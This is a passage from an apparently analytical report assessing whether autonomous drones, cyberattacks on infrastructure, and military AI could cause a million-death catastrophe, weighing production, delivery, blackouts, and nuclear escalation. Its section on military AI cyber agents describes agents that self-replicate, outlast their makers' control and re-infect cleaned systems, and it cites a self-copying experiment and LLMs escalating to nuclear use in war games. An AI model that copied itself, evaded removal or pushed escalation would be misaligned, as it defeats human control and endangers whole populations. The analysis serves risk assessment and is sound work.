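Maas and colleagues made the opposite mistake about military drones. They doubted that anyone could get enough of them for a global catastrophe within about a decade. They relied on a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Jane's that the world's armed forces would buy 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next ten years.

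Ukraine alone built nearly two million drones in 2024, or about 2,000 every nine hours. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, President Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. By June 2026 the two armies were launching thousands of drones at each other every day, and even 3,000 a day is more than a million a year.

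The comparison is a little unfair to Jane's, because its forecast covered the kind of aircraft that armed forces bought in 2019, while most of the drones in Ukraine are small machines that resemble hobby models. But Aguirre had small machines in mind, so the forecast was the wrong evidence for Maas and colleagues to use. They did note that dedicating the civilian drone industry to weapons could make a global catastrophe possible, and that governments might greatly expand production if they expected a major war. Governments have since greatly expanded production.

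Two million drones is about what Ukraine produced in 2024, so supply no longer rules out an attack on a million people by a state with a wartime industry. Supply remains a serious obstacle at the lowest success rate in the range, where the attack would need 40 million drones, which would take 20 years to build at Ukraine's 2024 rate. Killing ten million people at that success rate would take 400 million drones.

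Current production doesn't amount to a stockpile for mass killing, because both armies use up their drones at the front almost as fast as they get them. Most of the drones also still need a pilot. Both armies depend heavily on Chinese parts such as motors and batteries, so China could slow many other countries that tried to build a fleet of this size.

### Why delivery is the hardest part

Aguirre budgets as much for delivery as for the drones themselves. This is the least convincing part of his estimate, because the cost of reaching people depends on where they are and who is guarding them, and doesn't rise in proportion to the price of a drone.

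Small electric drones can't fly far. Turchin gives a typical range of one or two kilometres. A critic replying to Aguirre wrote that in 2020, 100-dollar models could fly only about 100 metres, and those with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Ranges have improved a great deal since, but the cheapest drones still can't fly far while carrying a weapon and a computer able to find people.

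The critic also pointed out that a drone flying at 20 kilometres an hour takes half an hour to travel 10 kilometres across a city. By then, most residents would have received warnings by phone or broadcast. Many people are indoors or in vehicles at any hour, and others would soon join them.

The success rate would therefore fall during an attack. Suppose half of the first tenth of the drones succeed, but only 5% of the rest do because people have taken cover. The average is then 9.5%, and hitting a million people takes about 10.5 million drones instead of 2 million. At 100 dollars each, the cost rises from 200 million dollars to about 1.05 billion, which a state could still pay. Moving five times as many drones into place undetected would be a much bigger problem.

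Under the definition of Maas and colleagues, the deaths in a global catastrophe must be spread across at least several regions of the world. War on the Rocks quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who worked with Russell on the 2018 reply, as imagining a million killer drones leaving the back of a single truck. Drones from one truck could reach only one area. To meet the definition, an attacker would have to prepare in many cities on different continents and strike them all at about the same time, because one attack would put every other country on guard.

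Ukraine needed about a year and a half to get 117 drones close to Russian air bases for Operation Spiderweb. Two million drones is about 17,000 times as many. An attacker could carry them in aircraft or missiles instead, but air defences are much better at finding those than at finding small drones. An attacker who can get large aircraft over enemy cities could also drop ordinary bombs.

Delivery is easier if the killing doesn't have to happen at once. The definition allows several years, and in a long war an army could launch drones at cities within range day after day. Millions of drones a year could kill a very large number of people even with a low success rate. This would take a war across several regions, though, and such a war would also kill many people in other ways.

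Maas and colleagues' doubts about supply no longer hold for a large state. Cost might stop a small group, but for a state it matters only in comparison with other weapons. Their most serious objection is about delivery, which they mention in a single sentence.

### States have other ways to kill a million people

China, Russia and the United States could build or buy the drones. All three have nuclear weapons, which kill faster and leave victims much less chance to take shelter.

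Drones aren't clearly cheaper than nuclear weapons either. Aguirre estimates that a 100-kiloton bomb would kill about 200,000 people in central San Francisco. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of 18 to 53 million dollars for a North Korean warhead. A warhead that killed that many people would cost 90 to 265 dollars per death, not counting the missile, compared with 400 dollars for Aguirre's drones. A country starting from nothing might still find drones cheaper, because developing nuclear weapons costs billions of dollars and requires materials that other governments watch closely.

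Choussat therefore expects swarms to appeal most to weaker states that want to deter a stronger enemy. Such a state could threaten terrible retaliation against cities within range, though it couldn't conquer anyone with the swarms. Kallenborn doubts that this would work well, because an enemy who thinks its defences might stop most of the drones may not be deterred. The state would also have to convince others that it had the weapons, which would give them time to prepare defences or bomb the factories.

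A government that attacked its own population would face fewer obstacles, because it would already control the roads and airspace and its victims would have no air defences. Kallenborn warns that some governments may want swarms for genocide, because software could select people by how they look. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, mostly with machetes and guns, but this took a very large number of participants. Autonomous weapons could let a government kill without relying on people who might refuse to take part.

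Even a million deaths in one country would not be a global catastrophe as Maas and colleagues define it, because the deaths would not be spread across several regions. This limit of the definition does not make the danger less serious, and Maas and colleagues single out mass repression and genocide as cases that need more research.

### Small groups and other people's factories

Russell and his colleagues think autonomy would shift power towards non-state groups, because such groups can't recruit tens of thousands of soldiers or pilots. They say Islamic State's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion would probably have bought millions of tiny drones if they had been available on a black market.

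The argument depends mostly on that "if". Islamic State also had to pay its fighters and run the territory it held, and nobody was selling such weapons. A group would need 200,000 drones to have enough to kill the 100,000 people in Aguirre's scenario, which is as many as Ukraine built in five weeks of 2024. The factories and the orders for parts would be hard to hide.

Past experience suggests that armed groups adopt drones slowly. According to the Hoover Institution, commercial drones first flew in the late 1990s, but insurgents didn't use them for surveillance until 2014 or for attacks until 2016. Even then, Islamic State needed a special unit to build and operate them. Kallenborn reports that it carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul, but he knew of no such group that had built a true swarm.

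Testing would be especially hard for a secret group. An army can fly thousands of drones over a training range and correct the faults, but the group would have to get a complicated system to work in a crowded city after few rehearsals, each of which would increase the risk of discovery. It would also need skilled engineers willing to take part in mass murder. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a lot of money, yet its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people.

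Transport creates a similar dilemma. Border officers might find a large shipment, but police might notice many small ones because each adds purchases, storage and people who could talk. Groups that control territory and have state backing, such as Hezbollah and the Houthis, have the best chance, but their enemies know where to retaliate because they hold territory.

A small group could still do great harm below the scale of a global catastrophe. A thousand drones with a 50% success rate would hit 500 people, which would be among the worst terrorist attacks in history. Hitting a million people would take 2,000 such attacks. A group with few resources also has simpler ways to kill, including guns and vehicles, which is probably one reason nobody has tried anything like the attack in the film.

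This could change if large armies begin to stockpile self-targeting drones. Governments might pass some to allied groups, and thieves or corrupt officers might sell others. Maas and colleagues add that a group might take control of an existing fleet through a cyberattack. In each case, the group would depend on drones built by a state, so limiting those stockpiles would do more to prevent such an attack than watching hobbyists.

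### Who would need autonomy?

Killing on this scale doesn't strictly require autonomy. On the night of 9 March 1945, about 300 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people. People flew the planes and chose the areas to burn. Nuclear missiles, which go to preset targets, could kill millions within an hour. A state with enough bombers or nuclear missiles doesn't need self-targeting drones, although the bombers would now have to get past much better air defences.

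However, an attack this large and sudden would need autonomy, whoever carried it out, if the weapon had to be a small drone that kills one person at a time. People move, so preset coordinates are little use, and someone or something has to find each victim. If a pilot can make two flights an hour, launching two million drones within one hour would take a million pilots, far more than any state has.

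If the attacker had a month instead, each pilot could make 20 flights in a ten-hour day, or 600 in all. About 3,300 pilots could launch the two million drones, and Russia and Ukraine each have thousands of pilots. But people would hide or flee after the first day, and the defenders would hunt for the pilots, so the main thing autonomy would add for a state is surprise.

Even over a month, a group with a few dozen members could not pilot enough small drones to attack 100,000 people, let alone a million, so it would need autonomy. But autonomy would solve only its shortage of pilots. The group would still have to get hundreds of thousands of drones, test them and move them into place, and today only a state could do that.

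## Could failing infrastructure or escalation turn disruption into a global catastrophe?

A drone has to reach each person it kills, but a long power cut can kill people hundreds of kilometres from the damage, because water pumps, food deliveries and hospitals all need electricity. An attack may also start a war that kills far more people than the attack itself. These indirect effects are the most likely way for an attack on infrastructure to cause a million deaths, the threshold Maas and colleagues use for a global catastrophe.

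### What would have to go wrong

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even severe disruption doesn't automatically become a global catastrophe, because spare equipment, skilled staff, other suppliers and emergency procedures limit the harm. Although electricity, transport, finance and health care depend on one another, a failure in one spreads to the rest only if those safeguards also fail.

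To kill millions, an outage would have to cover many regions at once, so that nobody nearby could send help. It would also have to outlast people's stocks of water, food, fuel and medicine, and something would have to stop engineers from repairing the damage. The Berlin fires met none of these conditions. Russia's repeated attacks have hindered repairs in Ukraine for years, but neighbouring countries can still send electricity, fuel and food. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz affected several continents for months, but reserves and other sources replaced about three-quarters of the missing oil.

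Stocks of essential supplies run out at very different speeds. A city's tanks usually hold about a day's water, and a hospital's generators often have fuel for only a few days. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the world's food reserves would last four to seven months and that stored diesel could run farm machinery for about a year. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, take 12 to 24 months to make, and by 2024 some American utilities were waiting up to four years for them. A grid that lost most of its transformers at once could therefore stay down longer than the food reserves would last.

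The 2003 blackout gives a rough idea of how large an outage would have to be to kill a million people. About 90 people died in New York City during the blackout, which cut power to the city's eight million residents for a little over a day, so the death rate was about ten per million per day. At that rate, 500 million people would have to go without power for 200 days before a million died. The death rate would rise steeply once taps ran dry and shops emptied. If it were ten times as high, a million people would die in 20 days, but the outage would still have to affect about 50 times as many people as lost power at once in Ukraine in November 2022.

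### Harvests without electricity

*No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different regions could withstand global catastrophes, defines "global catastrophic infrastructure loss" as the disruption of infrastructure and industry across at least a continent. The most likely cause is a long blackout, which would stop cold stores, transport and fertiliser factories at the same time.

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much food farmers could still grow. They divided the world's farmland into squares about nine kilometres across and fitted a statistical model to the yields of wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which supply 57% of the calories people eat. The model has the form

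ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

where μ is the expected yield in a square, each x is a condition such as nitrogen, irrigation or machinery, and each β measures how strongly that condition affects the yield. They then reduced the inputs to what a blackout would leave and calculated the yields again.

In the first year, farmers still have diesel, but electric irrigation pumps stop and supplies of fertiliser and pesticide fall by about 90%. After that, farmers have no machinery, pesticides or factory-made fertiliser, and rely on cattle for ploughing and manure.

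| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The losses are largest where farming is most industrial. Parts of central Europe could lose up to 75% of their harvest, while Africa would lose about 26% on average.

These estimates are probably too optimistic. The model leaves out seed supplies, and most corn grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year. It also assumes that people could make and distribute enough hand tools, and that some transport would continue. An earlier study estimated that yields would fall by 60%. The data are also imperfect, since the model implies that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides. It also compares farms that use many inputs with farms that have long managed with few, which may be a poor guide to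 what happens when a farmer loses a tractor overnight.

Moersdorf and colleagues don't estimate deaths. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues argue that even pre-industrial farming could in principle feed everyone. They put its yield at about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare, which would produce about two billion tonnes a year on the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland. Eight billion people need around 1.6 billion tonnes. That leaves little for seed, pests and waste, and people would have to eat most of the crops that now go to animals.

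The bigger problem is getting the food to people. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest fitting ships with sails, using animals to pull cars, and moving some people closer to farmland. They also propose a backup radio network of ten large transmitters and 4,000 receivers, costing about $5 million. It would put 80% of the world's population within a day's journey of instructions, even without motor transport.

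They think such a collapse is unlikely to directly cause human extinction. But a worldwide blackout lasting a year would almost certainly pass the threshold of one million deaths, even with good preparation, because that is only about one person in 8,000. It is doubtful whether any attack could cause such a blackout.

### How likely is a worldwide blackout?

Denkenberger and colleagues estimate the yearly chance of losing nearly all the world's industry at 0.3% on average in one model and 0.09% in another. Both figures cover every cause, including solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, cyberattacks, and pandemics that keep people from working. The two results are closer than these averages suggest, because the first model's range runs from 0.01% to 1% and the high end pulls up its average. Its median is about 0.1%.

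The numbers in both models are judgements. The first model relies largely on Denkenberger's estimates and a poll of a conference audience, and the second largely on Sandberg's estimates. Denkenberger's organisation, ALLFED, develops the kind of preparations the study recommends. The researchers knew of no quantitative estimate of the chance of a worldwide cyberattack, so their totals can't show how much of the risk comes from attackers.

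Later work makes solar storms, one of the natural causes, look less dangerous. *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* (Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger, 2024) modelled how these storms overheat transformers. It found that a storm of a size expected once in 10,000 years would leave about 1% of people in Europe and North America without power for months or years. Losing power for roughly ten million people would be a disaster, but far smaller than the loss of nearly all industry. The result assumes 33% spare transformer capacity everywhere and doesn't cover the other ways storms can disrupt grids.

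Among deliberate attacks, a nuclear explosion high above the ground could affect the largest area at once. It causes an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics. Moersdorf and colleagues write that one explosion could affect the whole mainland United States. In 2019, the American electricity industry's research institute instead expected a blackout across several states, with damage to only a few large transformers. An ordinary missile can carry the warhead to a preset point, so the attack doesn't need autonomy.

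Physical attacks on grids don't require autonomy either, because substations don't move. Gunfire at a Californian substation in 2013 disabled 17 transformers. Repairs took about a month, but the operator rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. To cause a global catastrophe, an attacker would have to do far worse damage to hundreds of sites on several continents and keep doing it. Russia has not managed sustained damage on that scale in Ukraine, even with thousands of missiles and drones.

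### Agents that go on attacking

Cyberattacks might get round this problem, because software needs no factories or supply lines. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, give the most detailed argument that they could. Their subject is AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state without human direction. The argument has five steps:

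1. States have reasons to build such agents. A threat to electricity, fuel or water is a way to coerce an enemy. An agent that would retaliate even after an enemy had destroyed its government might also deter an attack, which would appeal to states that can't afford nuclear weapons.
2. Competition pushes states to deploy the agents before they have tested them properly.
3. An agent copies itself to computers around the world, either because its designers intended this or because it works out that copies help it to complete its task.
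4. Different computers run different parts of the AI model, and several hold each part, so the network can replace whatever defenders remove.
5. The state loses control and the agent keeps attacking. Removing every copy might require engineers to rebuild large parts of the world's telecommunications.

The new danger is that an AI agent could keep doing harm after the attacker has stopped, surrendered or lost control. Iran had to keep threatening ships for nine months to keep disrupting trade, and a drone that nobody controls soon runs out of fuel. The NotPetya worm escaped its makers' control, but it couldn't change its methods when defenders found a way to stop it. An AI agent could change its methods, and might break into a power company's computers again after engineers had cleaned them. It could therefore prevent repairs, which have limited the damage from every attack so far.

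The incentives are plausible, though a state would also have strong reasons to keep a way to turn the agent off. NotPetya spread back into Russia, and an agent that attacks power grids indiscriminately could do much more damage to the state that built it. A government that expects an enemy to destroy it might accept that risk. The Soviet Union did so to some extent with Perimeter, which was built to launch Soviet nuclear weapons if it detected an attack and lost contact with the Kremlin, although it kept a few people in the launch process.

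In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar considered planning a whole operation the main technical weakness. AI agents have since run real campaigns from start to finish, but public reports don't describe any of them copying its own model onto victims' computers and surviving there. The closest evidence comes from experiments. In one by Xudong Pan and colleagues in 2024, two freely available models made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, on equipment the researchers had set up and with nobody trying to stop them.

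### Could defenders remove them?

An AI agent's size would slow its spread. NotPetya took up a few hundred kilobytes, which a 100-megabit connection can send in a few hundredths of a second. A capable AI model of 500 gigabytes would take about 11 hours to send, and it needs specialised chips that most office computers and power stations don't have. Smaller models transfer faster but are usually less capable.

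Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have already taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time. They add that an agent could put full copies only on powerful machines and leave tiny programs elsewhere. This is a good answer to the claim that defenders would quickly spot every copy, but the agent would then depend on a limited number of powerful machines, many of them in data centres whose owners can inspect or disconnect them. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that spreading one model over distant computers also makes it slow, but they regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

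Nobody could ever be certain of removing the last copy of the agent, probably, but a program can survive without doing much damage. The Conficker worm, released in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later, though by then it did little harm. A water company only needs to keep the agent out of its own pumps, not clear it from the whole internet. It can do that by disconnecting the pumps, provided that they work without the connection.

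Control systems differ from one power station to the next, which would slow an AI agent down, but thousands of copies of it could study different sites at the same time. Manual operation, which ended the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, is a stronger safeguard.

Not every operator could do the same. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate sections, keeping manual controls and storing essential records on paper, but note that many operators have put this off to save money or because they trust their outer defences. Manual control also requires trained staff at every site. A company may manage this for a few days with borrowed workers, but not necessarily for months.

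The effect of repeated attacks depends heavily on how long repairs take. In a steady campaign, the number of sites out of action is roughly the number that fail each day multiplied by the days needed to restore one. If agents shut down ten substations a day and engineers restore each in five days, about 50 will be out at any time. If the agents instead destroy transformers that take 400 days to replace, the number will climb towards 4,000.

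To cause a million deaths, then, an agent would probably have to destroy equipment, not just switch it off, at a great many sites before operators disconnected them. Hackers have occasionally damaged machinery, as with Stuxnet, but never on near this scale.

Dubber and Lazar point out that WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage, though neither could adapt. This supports their view that software needn't be sophisticated to spread widely. It doesn't show that an adaptive version could keep electricity off for months, because most of the damage was to data and business computers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that cyberattacks are not usually regarded as catastrophic risks, and the sceptics' point that economies recover from them remains a reasonable objection.

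People could plan and launch the first attack, and a preset worm could keep running after its makers died, but neither could easily keep finding new ways to break into systems for years after a government had fallen. A state could leave a team of hackers abroad with orders to carry on, but police might arrest them, or they might give up. Under the replacement test, this route therefore requires autonomy. But the evidence is weak on the points that matter most: whether an autonomous system could survive for long on other people's computers and cause lasting physical damage.

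The risk would also depend on how suddenly the agents arrive. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, written several years before today's agents existed, Turchin and Denkenberger considered computer viruses with limited AI. They thought that a virus affecting one kind of system would not cause human extinction, but that many viruses at once, or one that reached almost every computer, might cause a global catastrophe. If such viruses appeared gradually, security companies could prepare and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. Defenders have had that kind of warning from the AI-driven campaigns of 2026, but they would not get it from a state that kept a much better agent secret until a war.

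### Nuclear power plants

Maas and colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons could attack several nuclear power plants at once and contaminate land and food over a wide area. The worst accidents show how much harm a plant can do. After the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, about 160,000 people left their homes, and the strain of the evacuation contributed to more than 2,000 deaths. United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl accident would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. Some estimates of deaths across Europe reach about 60,000.

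It would take 250 accidents like Chernobyl to kill a million people if each caused 4,000 deaths, or 17 if each caused 60,000. The world has about 440 working reactors, so having 17 such accidents isn't physically impossible, but an attacker would have to cause a major release at many well-protected plants in several regions. Most modern reactors also have a strong containment building, which Chernobyl lacked.

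The war in Ukraine has exposed nuclear plants to this danger without causing a disaster. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest, in March 2022. It has since lost its outside power supply about ten times, and diesel generators have kept the cooling pumps running. All six reactors have been shut down since September 2022 and need much less cooling than working ones, so the plant's survival is only limited evidence that an operating plant would withstand the same outages. In February 2025 a drone made a hole in the shelter over the ruined Chernobyl reactor, but radiation levels outside stayed normal.

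Attacking a nuclear reactor doesn't require autonomous weapons, because reactors don't move and soldiers, piloted drones and preset missiles can all reach them. A long, continent-wide blackout might be more dangerous than a direct attack, because dozens of plants would need fuel for their backup generators while fuel deliveries were failing. Operators commonly store about a week's worth. Governments would presumably give the plants priority, but a fuel shortage there could still make a very large outage harder to repair.

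### If someone interrupted a programme to dim the sun

Some scientists have proposed cooling the Earth by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Nobody does this on a scale that affects the climate, so there is nothing to attack yet. If governments did it for decades while greenhouse gases built up, the particles would hide a growing amount of warming. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so if nobody replaced them, much of the hidden warming would return within about a decade, too fast for many farmers and ecosystems to adapt. Researchers call this a termination shock, and Maas and colleagues list an attack that causes one as a possible route to catastrophe.

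The climate scientists Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that governments could prevent it fairly easily if they kept spare aircraft and equipment and a few powerful countries supported the programme. Any of those countries could then restart the programme during the months before temperatures rose much. By this argument, it could survive anything but an extreme catastrophe.

The reply is convincing for a single attack, since the attacker would also have to destroy the spare equipment and keep several major powers from replacing it. It is less convincing for a world war or a worldwide blackout, when governments might be unable to restart the programme. Rebound warming would then worsen a catastrophe that had already begun. The severity of the rebound would also depend on how much warming the programme had been offsetting.

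Attackers wouldn't need autonomous weapons here either, because the runways and depots would be fixed targets. A government could also stop its own flights without any attack. The evidence comes from climate models and scenarios, so it supports the claim that a sudden stop would be harmful much better than the claim that an attack could cause one.

### From disruption to nuclear war

Nuclear war is a much more plausible way for a limited attack to end in millions of deaths. Maas and colleagues consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons to have "significantly higher" potential for global catastrophe than drone swarms. The weapons and the missiles to deliver them already exist. An American war plan from 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet and Chinese blocs alone.

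Even a smaller nuclear war could cause famine far from the fighting. Maas and colleagues cite research on a war in which 100 nuclear weapons strike cities and smoke from the fires blocks sunlight. Corn and wheat harvests in the United States and China would fall by about 20% to 40% for five years, and up to two billion people could face starvation. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise and how long it would stay, but a nuclear war could pass the one-million threshold even if smoke didn't reduce harvests.

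Maas and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely.

| Use or effect of AI | How it could lead to nuclear war | Role of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Launch decisions | A false alarm triggers a launch | Essential if no person approves the launch |
| Faster fighting | Leaders decide before they have checked the facts | Raises the odds by leaving people less time |
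| Supporting systems, such as power grids and intelligence | A distant fault cuts off warnings or communications | Not essential, because ordinary software can fail too |
| False information | Leaders misread a crisis, or a third country provokes one | Not essential, because people can spread forgeries |
| Cyberattacks on command systems | A state fears that it is losing control of its weapons | May raise the odds by making attacks faster and more common |
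| Tracking of nuclear forces | A state strikes first, or fears that its rival will | May help in long searches, such as for submarines |

Attacks on infrastructure, including cyberattacks, could lead to a global catastrophe if they disable systems that support nuclear forces. Some satellites, radars and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state might disable one to gain an advantage in a conventional battle, and the enemy might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Even modest damage could be catastrophic, because the enemy's interpretation matters more than the number of people who lost a service.

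People can create this danger without autonomous weapons. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck a Russian radar station that detects incoming nuclear missiles. A year later, in Operation Spiderweb, pilots steered drones into bombers from Russia's nuclear forces. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons in either case, so such attacks don't inevitably escalate. But two cases are too few to show that the risk is small, particularly as Russia knew who had attacked and could see that no nuclear strike was following.

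An attack by an unsupervised agent might be harder to interpret. If the agent entered a nuclear command system by mistake, its government might not know and might sincerely deny it. The enemy would have to decide whether to believe the denial. This confusion could arise without autonomy, since human hackers also make mistakes and governments also lie, but autonomous agents could make it more likely by causing more unintended intrusions.

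In 1983 a computerized Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The incident is a good argument for keeping people in the process, although another officer might have believed the report. According to Dubber and Lazar, nuclear-armed states have publicly indicated that they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. That makes a fully automatic launch one of the less likely dangers, at least for now, but it doesn't address AI that advises leaders, shortens their deadlines or gives them bad information.

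In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five AI language models play the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These results are a reason for caution, but they don't measure the risk, because the models are now old and a game without real consequences is a poor test of what a government would do with a model's advice.

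Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues cite a model-based estimate of 1.7% a year for the average chance of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. If that had applied every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without such a war would have been 0.983⁷⁷, or about 27%. The absence of such a war therefore suggests that the estimate may be too high, but doesn't disprove it.

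Even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war matters a great deal. If the chance is 1% a year, a war would kill 100 million people, and military AI raises the chance to 1.1%, then AI adds an average of 100,000 deaths a year. The increase is invented for the example, and AI could also reduce the danger by helping analysts recognise false alarms. The evidence that nuclear war could kill millions is very strong, but the evidence that autonomy makes it more likely is mostly plausible reasoning, past accidents and a few simulations.

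The race to develop AI could also lead to war without any attack on infrastructure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a path in which rivalry over the technology raises tension until a minor event starts a conflict, but it assigns no probability to this. The rivals might be competing to build autonomous weapons, among other things, but the war could start without anyone using them.
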